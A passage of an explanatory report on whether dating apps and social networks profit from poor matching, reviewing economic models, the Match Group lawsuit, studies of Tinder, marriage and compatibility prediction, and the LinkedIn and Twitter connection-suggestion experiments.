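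Wittbrodt's result also requires lower types to be willing to accept each other instead of holding out for someone better. The paper's sufficient condition for this can be demanding. With matches worth 4, 2 and 1 as before, and very patient users, the condition holds only if people spend more than 60 per cent of their time without a partner. That might describe freelancers who take occasional short jobs, but hardly people looking for a spouse. When the condition fails, the platform may still match efficiently, but mismatches can become profitable.

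"Efficient" matching can also leave people out. If the two types are equally common, Wittbrodt's formula implies that the platform earns more by serving only the higher type. If the platform can control how often people meet, as well as whom they meet, it may slow down matching on the basic plan so that higher types buy the faster one.

### Quick introductions and failed relationships

A platform can also profit after a match, if the relationship fails and both people come back. In *Search, Matching, and Online Platforms*, Antler, Bird and Fershtman (2024) model people who differ in taste, but no one is more desirable overall. The platform rules out pairs whose tastes it predicts are too different and lets the others meet at random. Once matched, a couple leaves the platform and gradually learns how well they suit each other. If the fit is poor, either person can end the relationship and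 pay a fee to search again. Newcomers join free, as they do on many apps.

The platform's average income from one user is

income = (1/γ − 1) × fee

where γ is the share of matches that last. If half of them last, the average user has one failed relationship and pays once. If only a quarter last, the average user has three failures and pays three times. At a fee of $20, the platform earns $20 in the first case and $60 in the second.

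Faster search raises the platform's profit. When people can meet someone new quickly, they are more willing to end a mediocre relationship, so they return more often. Better predictions of who will suit whom reduce its profit, because more couples stay together. A monopoly therefore has a reason to invest in faster search but not in better predictions, although users benefit from both.

This result depends largely on the first search being free. The platform earns nothing when a newcomer's first match lasts, however good its prediction was. It would have more reason to predict accurately if it could charge newcomers for accuracy. Antler and colleagues say their findings fit apps that offer huge numbers of unpromising candidates, but an app might do the same simply because compatibility is hard to predict.

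Shops and search engines can gain from delay too. In *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007), a company guides each consumer to two stores and earns money from every visit. It may send people to the store they like less first, much as supermarkets put milk at the back so that customers walk past everything else. The most profitable amount of diversion depends on how many people it drives away. Suppose 100 shoppers come and each store visit earns the company $1. If it sends them to the right store first, it makes $100. If it sends them to the wrong one first, it makes $200 as long as everyone still comes, but only $80 if 60 of them stay away.

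People on a dating app reject each other, whereas a store does not turn away a willing customer. Gieselmann notes that a matching platform can therefore prolong search in an extra way, by recommending people to partners who will refuse them.

### An experiment with 465,000 employers

These papers are theoretical and do not test their predictions on a company's records. The closest direct evidence comes from a large online freelance platform that takes a fee from workers' earnings and sells them premium memberships. *How Do Intermediaries Shape Labor Market Efficiency?* (Haanwinckel, Sahni and Waisman, 2025) uses results the platform shared from an experiment it ran between May and July 2019. The platform randomly assigned about 465,000 employers to see either the usual search results or adverts that put premium members at the top of the page.

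The adverts raised the share of employers who clicked on a worker with a premium membership from 24.8 to about 26.4 per cent. But employers were no more likely to hire those workers, and less likely to hire workers who had never paid for membership. They had given some of their limited attention to people they did not hire, and the share who hired anyone fell from 29.3 to 29.0 per cent, a relative drop of 0.9 per cent.

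That is a small effect, but the platform loses money when hiring falls. Haanwinckel and colleagues roughly estimate that a drop of this size among the employers who saw the adverts would cost it more than $4 million in fees over three months. Premium memberships can offset such losses with money from workers who want to be seen. In the paper's model of the whole market, banning these memberships raises welfare, measured as output minus search costs, by 4.2 per cent.

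The experiment shows that giving paying members more prominence reduced the number of matches, but not that the platform wanted employers to search for longer. The 4.2 per cent figure is less certain than the fall in hiring because it comes from the model, which the researchers fitted to the experiment and the platform's internal data. The experiment also complicates Planet Money's suggestion that dating apps could solve their problem by charging only for successful matches. This platform already earned a fee on each hire, but its second source of income gave it an incentive to act in ways that reduced hiring.

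### Do competition and reputation prevent it?

If one platform wastes people's time, a rival could offer better matches and take its customers. In a model that Yue Wu and V. Padmanabhan describe in INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?*, a monopoly that can charge high subscriptions is reluctant to lose subscribers, so it has less reason to improve its technology. Intense competition keeps profits low and pushes companies to match people better. Network effects work against this, because a platform that matches people efficiently is left with fewer members to attract new ones.

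Wu and Padmanabhan also report that a senior executive at a recruiting firm complained to them that its matching technology satisfied clients faster than the sales team could replace them. The firm then tried out a less effective version. This is the most direct account of deliberately worse matching in this literature, but it is second-hand, the firm is unnamed, and the case does not involve dating. Wu and Padmanabhan say they are not accusing matchmaking firms of deliberately supplying poor technology.

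In other models, competition helps less reliably. *Search Diversion and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013) finds that its effect depends on how similar the rivals are. Two nearly identical platforms divert people less than a monopoly would, since users can easily switch. Moderately different platforms may divert people more, because customers are harder to win and each company tries to earn more from those it has. Very different platforms each behave like a monopoly. Gieselmann cites a 2024 study in which users saw Tinder and Bumble as almost unrelated products. If that is right, competition between them may do little to restrain either.

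In the job-market model by Haanwinckel and colleagues, stronger competition between platforms lowers the fees they charge on successful matches, and they replace the lost income by favouring premium members more heavily. Competition makes workers and employers worse off as a whole, but it helps them if premium memberships are banned.

A platform may also show people fewer candidates as a way to compete. This gives each user less choice but also protects them from rivals, because the people they meet have fewer alternatives too. In *Competing by Restricting Choice*, Halaburda, Piskorski and Yildirim (2016) show that such a platform can survive alongside one that offers unlimited choice, because people with poorer prospects elsewhere will pay more for the restricted version. So a short list of candidates is not enough to show that a company is holding back good matches.

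Reputation could restrain a platform even without a close rival. In Hagiu and Jullien's 2013 model, a platform that could secretly change its design after people had joined would divert all of them. Consumers would expect this and be less willing to join, so the platform does better if it can credibly promise restraint or build a reputation for it. But users can enforce such a promise only if they notice when the platform breaks it. A shopper can see that the milk is at the back of the store, whereas someone who has had no good dates in six weeks cannot easily tell whether to blame the algorithm, their photos or bad luck.

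Match Group denies that there is a paradox. A spokesperson told Planet Money that the company depends on "successful outcomes" rather than on holding people's attention. By the company's account, happy couples recommend the apps to their friends, and former users regularly send it wedding invitations.

A dating app could plausibly recover the revenue it loses to a successful match through referrals. Planet Money cites a Morgan Stanley finding that paying users spend $18 to $19 a month. If two subscribers leave together when each would otherwise have paid for six more months, the company loses about $220. One friend who joins on their recommendation and subscribes for a year would replace that revenue. Unhappy users also leave eventually, and they are unlikely to recommend the app. The company would still lose money if most couples recruited nobody, or only friends who would have joined anyway.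 Settling the question requires knowing how many extra subscribers each departing couple brings in. Match Group's retention measure cannot show this, because it counts a happy couple's departure as a loss like any other.

Dating apps may also get worse without anyone tampering with the matches. Planet Money suggests that people who lie about wanting a relationship may drive away those who want one, just as sellers of bad used cars can drive honest sellers out of the market. To a user, the result might look much like deliberate mismatching.

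### The lawsuit over addictive design

On Valentine's Day 2024, a group of users filed a proposed class action against Match Group in a federal court in California (Ortutay, 2024, *Dateless?*). They alleged that Tinder, Hinge and The League use addictive, game-like features to trap people in a "perpetual pay-to-play loop" (quoted in MLex, *Litigation alleging dating apps have addictive design (US)*). The complaint also accused the company of using push notifications to exploit people's fear of missing a match (quoted in Gieselmann).

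These accusations describe different behaviour from the economic models. An app could recommend the best possible partners and still send manipulative notifications, or make poor matches without any addictive features. The complaint shares the models' central premise that the company earns more when people stay. *Match Group Doesn't Want You to Find Love* (Leiken, 2026) makes a similar case, drawing on experience inside the technology industry, where product meetings often dealt with how to bring users back. It likens the endless queue of profiles to a slot machine. However, the article is an opinion piece and gives no internal evidence from Match Group.

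Match Group called the claims "preposterous" and said that countless people had started relationships through its apps and then deleted them, according to Top Class Actions. It also argued that by accepting the terms of service, the users had agreed to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The users replied that the agreement was unfair and void. Clarkson Law Firm's *Dating app class-action must go to arbitration* (December 2024) reported that the court had sided with the company and told the users to bring their claims individually.

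The court case ended a year later, according to MLex's *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (2025). The ruling decided where the users could bring their claims, but left open whether Match Group had designed its apps to be addictive. A trial might have forced the company to hand over internal documents about what its software is designed to maximise. Arbitration is usually confidential, which Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Swiping Right to Arbitration* (2025) argues helps dating platforms protect their finances and goodwill. An arbitrator could therefore see those documents and decide the claims without the apps' other users finding out.

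## Have dating apps changed who pairs up, and are users better off?

Researchers outside the companies study dating apps mainly through surveys, marriage statistics and a few experiments. Their main difficulty is that people choose whether to use an app. If Tinder users have more partners than other people, the app may be the cause, or people who want more partners may be more likely to install it.

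### Tinder goes to college

Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong (2026), in *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults*, used Tinder's early marketing to get round this problem. Tinder recruited many of its first users through fraternities and sororities, the social clubs at American colleges. Whitney Wolfe Herd, then its head of marketing, would persuade the women at a sorority to install the app and then visit a fraternity, whose members opened it and saw women they knew. A student who promoted Tinder at Tufts University estimated in 2013 that 80 per cent of fraternity and sorority members there used it, compared with 40 per cent of all undergraduates.

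The researchers used a national health survey with about 1.1 million responses from full-time undergraduates between 2008 and 2019. They compared club members with other students at the same college in the same term, before and after summer 2013, when Tinder had just introduced swiping and an Android version. Suppose members went from 2.0 to 2.3 sexual partners a year, and other students from 1.4 to 1.5. The researchers would subtract the other students' increase of 0.1 from the members' increase of 0.3 and attribute the remaining 0.2 to Tinder. This works even though members had more partners to begin with, as long as the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, as they had before 2013.

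| Outcome | Average for all students | Change among club members, relative to other students |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual partners in the past year | 1.5 | Up 0.22 |
| Had sex in the past year | 67% | Up 3.1 points |
| In a relationship | 47% | No clear change |
| Living with a partner | 11% | No clear change |
| Had a traumatic or very difficult relationship in the past year | 32% | No clear change |
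| Experienced sexual assault in the past year | 8.7% | Up 1.9 points |
| Had chlamydia diagnosed or treated in the past year | 1.3% | Up 0.6 points |
| Felt severely depressed in the past month | 19% | Down 1.0 point |

Members had more partners but were no more likely to be in a relationship, and their relationships were neither better nor worse. This fits Antler and colleagues' prediction that people who can search more easily will try more partners before settling on one.

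Dating also became more unequal. The share of members with more than eight partners in a year rose by 0.6 percentage points, about a third of the average for all students. The share with at least one partner rose by only about a twentieth of its average, but that rise means the members with the most partners did not gain at the expense of those with the fewest. The increases were larger among men.

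The rise in reported sexual assault is the most serious harm in the study. The rise in chlamydia is harder to interpret, because members also took more HIV tests, and more testing finds more infections. Students might have exaggerated their number of partners, but Büyükeren and colleagues argue that people trying to look good would be unlikely to invent infections and assaults too.

Mental health improved slightly on average, mainly among women and among students who did not report an assault. The improvement remained when the researchers accounted for how much sex students had. They speculate that attention from other users raised students' self-esteem, but they did not test this directly.

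Büyükeren and colleagues also compared colleges with many club members to colleges with few, and the results were somewhat different. Sexual activity again rose more at the colleges where Tinder was more established, but students there also became more likely to live with a partner, and neither assault nor mental health changed significantly. The increase in cohabitation appeared among students outside the clubs. Tinder may have helped their relationships more because, unlike club members, they didn't already have parties where they could meet people. These estimates are less precise than those for club members, but they are evidence against the idea that Tinder only produced casual sex.

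None of these figures measures the effect of installing Tinder, because many students outside the clubs used it too. If the gap in use was 40 percentage points everywhere, as the Tufts estimate suggests, each extra user had about 0.55 more partners a year, but that calculation depends on one promoter's guess. The study also covers only students over a few years, and living together is a rough measure of commitment at age 20.

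### Fewer marriages?

*What Happens When Dating Goes Online?* (Ershov, Fong and Yildirim, 2026) studies the wider population by comparing American counties, covering dating websites from 2002 to 2013 and mobile apps from 2017 to 2023. A county full of single people will have both heavy app use and few marriages, even if the apps have no effect. The researchers therefore predicted each county's use partly from use in counties 20 to 100 kilometres away. Having more users nearby makes an app more worthwhile, and the researchers assumed that these users affect local marriages only by increasing local use.

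By this method, a 1 per cent increase in app use lowered marriages by 0.40 per cent and divorces by 0.33 per cent. Fewer marriages lead to fewer divorces, so the drop in divorces is not evidence that couples became happier. Apps for LGBTQ+ users, however, slightly raised the number of marriages. Earlier dating websites had no clear effect on marriage, but a 1 per cent increase in their use raised divorces by 0.50 per cent, mostly because of users over 35. Some married people may have left their spouses because they could now see who else was available.

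These estimates are fragile. They use dating app use in nearby counties to predict local use, and that predictor is weak. It scores between 2 and 3 on a standard test of strength in the marriage and divorce estimates, while economists usually want at least 10, so the results can be far from the truth. A direct comparison of counties over time, without this predictor, shows no clear effect on marriage or divorce in either period. Ershov and colleagues say that their method relies on strong assumptions and that they cannot conclude whether people are better or worse off.

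### Do apps pair like with like?

Assortative matching, the pairing of similar people, could rise or fall when dating moves online. Apps introduce people who don't share a school, workplace or church. But they also help people who want a partner of the same race or education level find one, especially if the app sells a filter for it.

Studies disagree about how online dating affects interracial pairing. Hwang and colleagues found sizeable links between exposure to dating platforms and interracial marriage in American census surveys. The links varied by platform, and those for education were weaker. Ershov and colleagues used the same surveys and found that mobile apps increased the share of same-race couples, while websites had no effect on it.

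The size of that second result is hard to believe. According to the estimate, doubling app use in an average county would raise the share of married couples in which both spouses are the same race by more than four percentage points within a year. But the surveys count all married couples, and one year's weddings add only a few per cent to that total.

Ershov and colleagues found that dating websites reduced the share of couples with the same level of education, mainly because more women married less educated men, but that apps had no clear effect. Kowal and colleagues cite several studies in which couples who met online were less alike in education, ethnicity or religion than other couples. Meeting online may cause this difference, but people who are open to a partner from another background may also be more willing to look online.

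*Marriage Market Sorting in the U.S.* (Cheremukhin, Restrepo-Echavarria and Tutino, 2024) finds that sorting by education, age, race, income and skill hardly changed between 2008 and 2021, while online dating became the most common way to meet. This suggests that apps have not greatly changed who marries whom nationally, though an opposing change of about the same size could have hidden their effect.

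From 1960 to 2020, couples became more alike in income, education and skill. Cheremukhin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the growing number of women with degrees and jobs. When high earners marry each other instead of lower earners, the gap between households widens. The researchers estimate that between 1980 and 2020, people's choice of partners added 3 points to the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 to 100.

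The paper traces this 3-point increase to four decades of changes in whom people married, and finds almost no change during the years when dating apps spread. It does not support Fortune's (2024) report that the apps' popularity caused the increase.

### Are couples who met online happier?

Kowal and colleagues asked people in 50 countries to rate their satisfaction with their relationship from 1 to 5. Among couples who got together in 2010 or later, those who met offline averaged 4.28 and those who met online averaged 4.20, after adjustments for age, gender, social status and relationship length. The gaps in intimacy, passion and commitment were just as narrow. The paper describes the difference in commitment as moderate, but the averages are 4.31 and 4.23, a difference too small for most couples to notice.

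Other studies differ on whether couples who meet online do better or worse. In research funded by the dating site eHarmony, John Cacioppo and colleagues surveyed 19,131 Americans who had married between 2005 and 2012. Those who had met online were slightly more satisfied and less likely to have divorced. A study described by PsyPost (2024) found no significant difference between couples who met on apps and couples who met in person. Kowal and colleagues suggest that online dating may have changed as quick swiping replaced long profiles and questionnaires. If so, the older and newer results could both be right.

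Self-selection makes all these comparisons hard to interpret. People who look for partners online may differ from others in confidence, personality or how they behave in relationships. Kowal and colleagues weighted respondents so that the online and offline groups matched in age, gender, social status and relationship length, and the gap remained. But weighting cannot correct for traits the survey did not measure. The survey also missed couples who had already broken up, so if one group's unhappy relationships end sooner, its remaining couples will look happier.

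Even a perfect comparison of couples would not show whether apps make people better off. Imagine a town with 80 couples whose average satisfaction is 4.3. An app then brings together 40 people who would otherwise have stayed single, and these 20 new couples average 4.0. Couples who met online are less satisfied than the rest, and the town's average has fallen to 4.24, but nobody is worse off and 40 people have found a partner. Comparing couples can also understate the harm apps do, because a survey of couples leaves out anyone who spends three years on apps and meets nobody.

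### Can software predict compatibility?

Dating sites have long claimed they can find compatible partners by asking the right questions. In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel tested this idea with speed-dating events. Single people completed more than 100 measures of their traits and preferences, then went on a series of four-minute dates. The researchers used machine learning to see whether the answers predicted who would want whom.

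Suppose Maya is keen on Tom after their date. She may be easily attracted to people, or nearly everyone may like Tom. A matchmaker would need to predict the attraction that remains after allowing for both, because only that part is specific to Maya and Tom. The software predicted 4 to 18 per cent of the variation in how readily people felt attracted to others, and 7 to 27 per cent of the variation in how attractive others found them. It could not predict any of the variation specific to the pair. *Imagining Algorithms to Believe In* (Narr, 2022) cites the study as evidence against the compatibility claims of dating websites.

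In a 2020 paper, Joel, Eastwick and many colleagues pooled 43 studies of established couples to find out what predicts the quality of a relationship. People's descriptions of the relationship itself, such as how committed their partner seemed, predicted up to 45 per cent of the variation in quality at the start of a study. Individual characteristics, such as anxiety and general satisfaction with life, predicted up to 21 per cent, but added nothing once the researchers knew how people saw the relationship. Whether a relationship would get better or worse over time was largely unpredictable. Before two people meet, a dating site can ask how anxious each of them is, but not how committed their partner seems.

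Both papers relied on questionnaires, whereas a modern app also has photos, swipes and messages. These records can be a good guide to who will pair up. Büyükeren and colleagues describe a 2010 study that estimated the preferences of 6,000 online daters. The daters' matches closely resembled those that Gale and Shapley's procedure would have given them. But an app may predict mutual likes only from who is popular and what sort of photo each person responds to, so its success does not show that it can predict which couples will be happy together.

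This weakens the common accusation that dating companies hide users' ideal partners, since an app can't hide an ideal partner without knowing who that is. But an app can estimate who is likely to reply, so it could still profit from withholding those people.

### When a compatibility score makes itself true

OkCupid, a dating site that calculated match percentages from users' answers to questions, tested in 2014 whether the percentage itself influenced users. It told pairs with a match of about 30 per cent that their match was 90 per cent. These users sent more first messages, and their exchanges were more likely to reach four messages, which OkCupid counted as a real conversation. Christian Rudder, one of the site's founders, described the experiment on the company's blog.

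The company then told well-matched pairs that they were poorly matched. These pairs had conversations about as often as poorly matched pairs who were told they were well matched. Pairs correctly told that they had a high score did best, so the calculation seems to have contained some useful information, but the displayed score mattered about as much. OkCupid told users their correct scores after the experiment ended. Narr notes that the company faced a backlash for inflating the percentages.

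A high match score can be self-fulfilling because people act on it. Someone who sees "90 per cent" is more likely to write, take trouble over the message and forgive a dull reply. Narr cites research by Liesel Sharabi that found that people who believe in matching algorithms tend to reveal more about themselves before a date, and that this makes the date more likely to go well.

A dating site could assign match scores at random and still find that they seemed to work, because users act on the scores they see. If it told 100 pairs that they were a 90 per cent match, 20 of them might have a real conversation. If it told another 100 that they were a 30 per cent match, only 10 might. High-scoring pairs would then do twice as well as low-scoring ones, although the scores meant nothing. To test whether a score really predicts anything, a company has to hide it from some users or, like OkCupid,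 show them a false one.

Hinge's early results for Most Compatible, its daily suggestion, have the same weakness, because users could already see from the feature's name that they were supposed to suit each other. OkCupid's experiment measured only messages, so it cannot show whether the effect of such encouragement lasts beyond the first few dates.

### What users believe about Tinder

Many users expect the algorithm to work against them. *When the "Matchmaker" Does Not Have Your Interest at Heart* (2024) draws on 7,043 reviews of Tinder and interviews with 30 of its users. People blamed the algorithm for damaging their self-esteem, sabotaging possible relationships, encouraging antisocial behaviour and misrepresenting or marginalising certain groups. Some attributed these harms to a conflict of interest, saying that Tinder promises to find them a partner but earns more if they keep looking.

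Users who held this theory suspected Tinder of hiding their profiles, manipulating their matches and recommending large numbers of people who would never match with them. The study examines what people believe about the algorithm, not the algorithm itself. An app that ranked candidates only by a user's own taste would also recommend many people who were unlikely to like that user back, even if it wasn't designed to keep users single. The reviews also can't show how common these beliefs are, because people who write reviews are not typical users.

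The beliefs still matter because they change how people behave. To confuse the algorithm, some users acted against their own inclinations. If they reject people they like, the software will learn the wrong tastes and may recommend worse candidates, which would seem to confirm the original suspicion.

Narr compared discussions among OkCupid and Tinder users on Reddit and interviewed 48 people who had used dating platforms. Few interviewees knew much about how the algorithms worked, but before apps took over, online daters had valued algorithms that they could understand and that let them choose what to disclose. On OkCupid's website, they answered questions, said how much each one mattered and decided whether others could see their answers. Tinder's software instead learns mostly from users' behaviour.

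### Is it the app or the algorithm?

Most of the evidence on outcomes concerns the effect of having an app at all. When Tinder reached a college, students got a large pool of nearby people, a quick way to look through them, a rule that only users who had liked each other could talk, and a ranking algorithm. Büyükeren and colleagues measured the combined effect, so their results cannot show whether the ranking made any difference. Ershov and colleagues cannot isolate the ranking either, because they combine use of many sites and apps that rank people differently.

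A few studies isolate a single feature. For *One-Way Mirrors in Online Dating* (2016), Ravi Bapna and colleagues worked with a dating website that let 50,000 randomly chosen new users view profiles without leaving a trace. These users viewed more profiles than a similar group without the feature, but got fewer matches. A visible visit had hinted at interest, and without that hint, other people were less likely to make contact. Büyükeren and colleagues cite another study, in which members of a dating website who started using its mobile app viewed more profiles, logged in throughout the day and behaved more impulsively. Both studies show that design affects behaviour, but neither changed what the ranking was meant to optimise.

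A company could test how its ranking objective affects users by ranking for mutual likes in some cities and for retention in others. It would need to randomise whole cities rather than individual users, because users in the same city compete for attention. If a new ranking moved one woman to the top of people's lists, she might get replies that would otherwise have gone to her neighbour. Comparing the two women would then overstate the benefit of the new ranking, because the difference between them would include the neighbour's loss as well as her own gain.

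The company would also have to contact people after they left, perhaps a year later, and ask whether they were in a relationship and how it was going. Dating companies already have the users and software for such a trial, but outside researchers cannot run one without their help.

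## How do suggested connections change networks and communities?

Facebook, LinkedIn and X suggest people to add or follow, much as a dating app suggests people to date. A dating app's suggestion mainly affects the two people it matches, but each accepted suggestion on a social network also adds a link that the software uses to choose its next suggestions for people close to them in the network.

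### Friends of friends

The simplest method of suggesting connections counts the contacts that two people share. If Fay and Hana both know Gus but not each other, they have one shared contact. Once they connect, the three form a triangle, and network researchers call this triadic closure.

In a hypothetical network, six people form a chain: Dina knows Ed, Ed knows Fay, Fay knows Gus, Gus knows Hana, and Hana knows Ivo. The software suggests the pair with the most shared contacts and chooses at random if pairs tie. At the start, four pairs have one shared contact each, and the software picks Ed and Gus.

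| Accepted suggestion | Contacts they shared | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ed and Gus | Fay | Dina now shares a contact with Gus, and Ed shares one with Hana |
| Dina and Gus | Ed | Dina and Fay now share two contacts, more than any other pair |
| Dina and Fay | Ed and Gus | Dina, Ed, Fay and Gus all know each other |

Dina and Ivo began in matching positions, at opposite ends of the chain with one contact each. Dina now has three contacts and Ivo still has one. If the software had started with Fay and Hana instead, Ivo could have ended up in the close group, with Dina outside it.

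Real systems also learn from past behaviour. LinkedIn's "People You May Know" predicts whether a member will invite someone, whether that person will accept, and how much the two will interact afterwards, then combines the predictions using weights that the company sets. The first two predictions give the probability of a match, as on a dating app, while the third favours pairs who are likely to interact more. The number of shared contacts is still one of the most important inputs. Meta, X and LinkedIn all name shared connections and common interests in public explanations of their suggestions, according to *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026).

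### The LinkedIn experiments

The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that acquaintances help job seekers more than close friends do, because they hear about different vacancies. Later studies of large online networks seemed to contradict him. Karthik Rajkumar of LinkedIn, Sinan Aral of MIT and three colleagues tested the theory with experiments LinkedIn had run on its suggested connections, and published the results in *Science* in 2022.

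In 2015, LinkedIn randomly assigned more than 4 million members, nearly all of them American, to different versions of the algorithm that suggests connections. Some versions led members to connect with more people who shared few of their contacts, and others with more people who shared many. The members formed over 19 million new connections. In 2019, LinkedIn did the same with more than 16 million members around the world, who formed about 2 billion connections, made 70 million job applications and started 600,000 new jobs.

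The researchers measured the strength of a tie between two members as

strength = M ÷ (D₁ + D₂ − M − 2)

where M is the number of contacts they share and D₁ and D₂ are their total numbers of contacts. Subtracting 2 leaves out the two members themselves. If one has 61 contacts, the other has 51 and they share 10, they know 100 other people between them, so the strength is 0.10. The researchers also counted the messages that the two exchanged.

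A job move counted as following a tie when a member joined a company where a contact had worked at least a year earlier, and the two had already been connected for a year. In the raw records, members most often followed their close contacts. But close contacts are often colleagues in the same trade, who may end up at the same firms without helping each other.

The pattern changed when the researchers looked only at differences created by the random assignment. The chance of a job move rose with the number of shared contacts up to about ten, then fell. When tie strength was measured by messages instead, ties with the fewest messages led to the most moves. Moderately weak ties were about twice as effective as strong ones, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald, though the chance that any single tie would lead to a job stayed well below 1 per cent.

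Granovetter's theory does not explain why the very weakest ties, measured by shared contacts, did worse than moderately weak ones. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) finds a similar pattern in simulations of complex contagion, where people act on something only after hearing it from several contacts.

The results on job moves come from the 2015 experiment. The researchers had not had time to follow the 2019 members into new jobs, so they used job applications instead. Weak ties produced more applications in industries that rely heavily on software, and strong ties produced more in industries that use less of it. Neither experiment shows that better suggestions raise total employment, because a member who hears about a vacancy from an acquaintance may take a job that another applicant would have got.

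### Did members agree to take part?

LinkedIn did not tell members about the tests while they were running, as Business Standard's *LinkedIn ran social experiments on over 20 million users for 5 years* (2022) points out. Michael Zimmer, who studies data ethics at Marquette University, told the New York Times that some users seemed to have had better access to jobs than others. LinkedIn replied that it had followed its user agreement and privacy policy. Rajkumar said that "no one was put at a disadvantage to find a job".

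That assurance is hard to reconcile with the findings. If moderately weak ties lead to more job moves, members whose version of the algorithm suggested fewer such ties probably had a slightly worse chance of changing jobs. LinkedIn could fairly say that nobody knew this beforehand and that any version would have favoured some kinds of contact, but neither point explains why it could not have told members about the experiment.

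The bioethicist Craig Klugman argues in The Hastings Center's *Clicking ‘Accept’ Is Not Informed Consent* that people should at least know they are research subjects, or learn about it afterwards if telling them in advance would spoil the result. By his count, LinkedIn members would have to read 46 pages of terms and policies to discover that the company could experiment on them. MIT's ethics board had approved the study, but as a private company LinkedIn was not legally bound by American rules on human subjects research.

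Aral defended the experiments as a way to find a better algorithm and then give it to everyone. By the time of the New York Times report, LinkedIn had used the findings in other features, including one that tells members when a contact's company is hiring, but had not used them to change "People You May Know".

### Popular accounts gain the most

Twitter, now X, introduced its "Who to Follow" suggestions over about a week in the summer of 2010. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after it. New follows rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. Counting clicks on the suggestions would have been less reliable, because some people would have followed the same accounts anyway, and others noticed a suggestion and followed the account later.

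Accounts of every size gained followers faster. Daily growth rose by 20 per cent on average, but by about 50 per cent for accounts with at least 100,000 followers and roughly 15 per cent for those with fewer than 10,000.

Su and colleagues prove that, in a randomly connected network, a friend-of-friend method suggests each account roughly in proportion to its number of followers. That would add the same percentage to everyone's following. But the largest accounts had been growing by only about 0.1 per cent a day, while accounts with a few hundred followers grew by about 0.3 per cent. If suggestions add 0.05 percentage points to both rates, the large account's growth rate rises by half and the small account's by a sixth. Users were also more than three times as likely to accept a suggestion for one of the most popular accounts as they were to accept the average suggestion.

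The network as a whole changed only a little. The share of new follows that went to accounts with more than 10,000 followers rose from 25 to 29 per cent. The share between accounts that already had a connection in common rose from 72 to 75 per cent, and slightly fewer people followed back.

Those figures cover a few weeks. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023) simulates longer periods and finds that friend-of-friend suggestions can spread contacts more evenly at first but much less evenly later. Some of the effect remains after the suggestions stop, because the added links lead to others. In the chain of six people, Dina would keep her new contacts if the software were switched off, and they could still introduce her to theirs.

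### Who becomes less visible

Ana-Andreea Stoica and colleagues at Columbia University studied data on 550,000 Instagram users from before the app began suggesting friends of friends. Women made up 54 per cent of the users but 48 per cent of those with at least ten likes or comments. The researchers calculated whom two standard suggestion methods would have recommended. Women would have made up 36 per cent of the users recommended at least ten times under one method and 30 per cent under the other, judging by the figures in Martineau (2018), *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*.

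This happened because men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on a man's photo as on a woman's, while women favoured other women by a factor of only 1.1. Men therefore had a small advantage in the existing network, and the methods enlarged it by using that network to choose whom to suggest. The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) quotes the researchers' conclusion that such algorithms "simply amplify bias in networks where it exists".

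If men's photos were better, that could explain some of the original gap, but not why women's share fell further under the suggestion methods, because the photos were the same in every comparison. The study did not test Instagram's own algorithm, which may work differently.

A mathematical model suggests that if people prefer contacts from their own group, a minority ends up with a smaller share of links than its share of the population, and that friend-of-friend suggestions reduce that share further.

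### Do suggestions polarise people?

*Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (Santos, Lelkes and Levin, 2021) reports a simulation in which suggesting connections between people with many shared contacts produced close-knit groups whose opinions drifted apart, even when nobody avoided people who disagreed with them. When some people responded to opponents by shifting their opinions further away and others by shifting closer, connecting people from different parts of the network made opinions more moderate.

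Dantas Franco and colleagues extend this model with software that can also match people by opinion. When it goes by shared contacts, the chance that it suggests a particular candidate is, apart from a small random element,

chance = s^η ÷ (the sum of s^η for all candidates)

where s is the number of contacts shared with the candidate and η sets how heavily the software relies on that number. For candidates with 1, 2 and 4 shared contacts, η = 1 gives chances of 14, 29 and 57 per cent. With η = 2, they become 5, 19 and 76 per cent. Each person accepts one suggestion and drops an existing contact at random. Everyone then adjusts their opinion towards those of their contacts, and the process repeats.

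In one model, relying heavily on either shared contacts or similar opinions split the population into opposing camps. But matching by opinion broke the network apart more easily, and adding a little weight on shared contacts helped to keep it together. Friend-of-friend suggestions can therefore look harmful compared with random introductions but helpful compared with matching by opinion. Results differ between models, however. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (Veider, Jäger and Tang, 2026) finds more polarisation when people choose new contacts among friends of friends than when they can connect to anyone who shares their opinion.

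With random suggestions, everyone in the extended model eventually agrees, but on a view to one side of neutral, so low polarisation does not necessarily mean moderation.

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, tested Twitter's actual follow suggestions before the 2022 American elections. They created 20 accounts, each of which began by following one Senate candidate. Half then followed everyone Twitter suggested, and the others followed people their existing contacts had retweeted. The researchers also examined 928 real followers of the same candidates.

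| Average share of followed accounts that leaned the candidate's way | Followed Twitter's suggestions | Followed people their contacts retweeted | Real followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican candidate | 20% | 79% | 43% |
| Democratic candidate | 41% | 51% | 47% |

Twitter's suggestions led to tightly connected groups, as the models predict, but these groups were more politically mixed than the others. Accounts that started by following a Republican also had fewer chances to see misleading claims about the election if they followed the suggestions. Close-knit networks are evidently not always politically uniform, so the models' assumption that one leads to the other needs testing.

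The audit was small, and its accounts had blank profiles and never liked or posted anything. Real users give the software more information and choose which suggestions to accept. The researchers measured only whom the accounts followed, so the audit cannot show whether anyone's views would have changed. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommendation and polarisation, finds the same weakness more widely, with stronger evidence that algorithms affect what people see than that they change attitudes.

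### Facebook's groups

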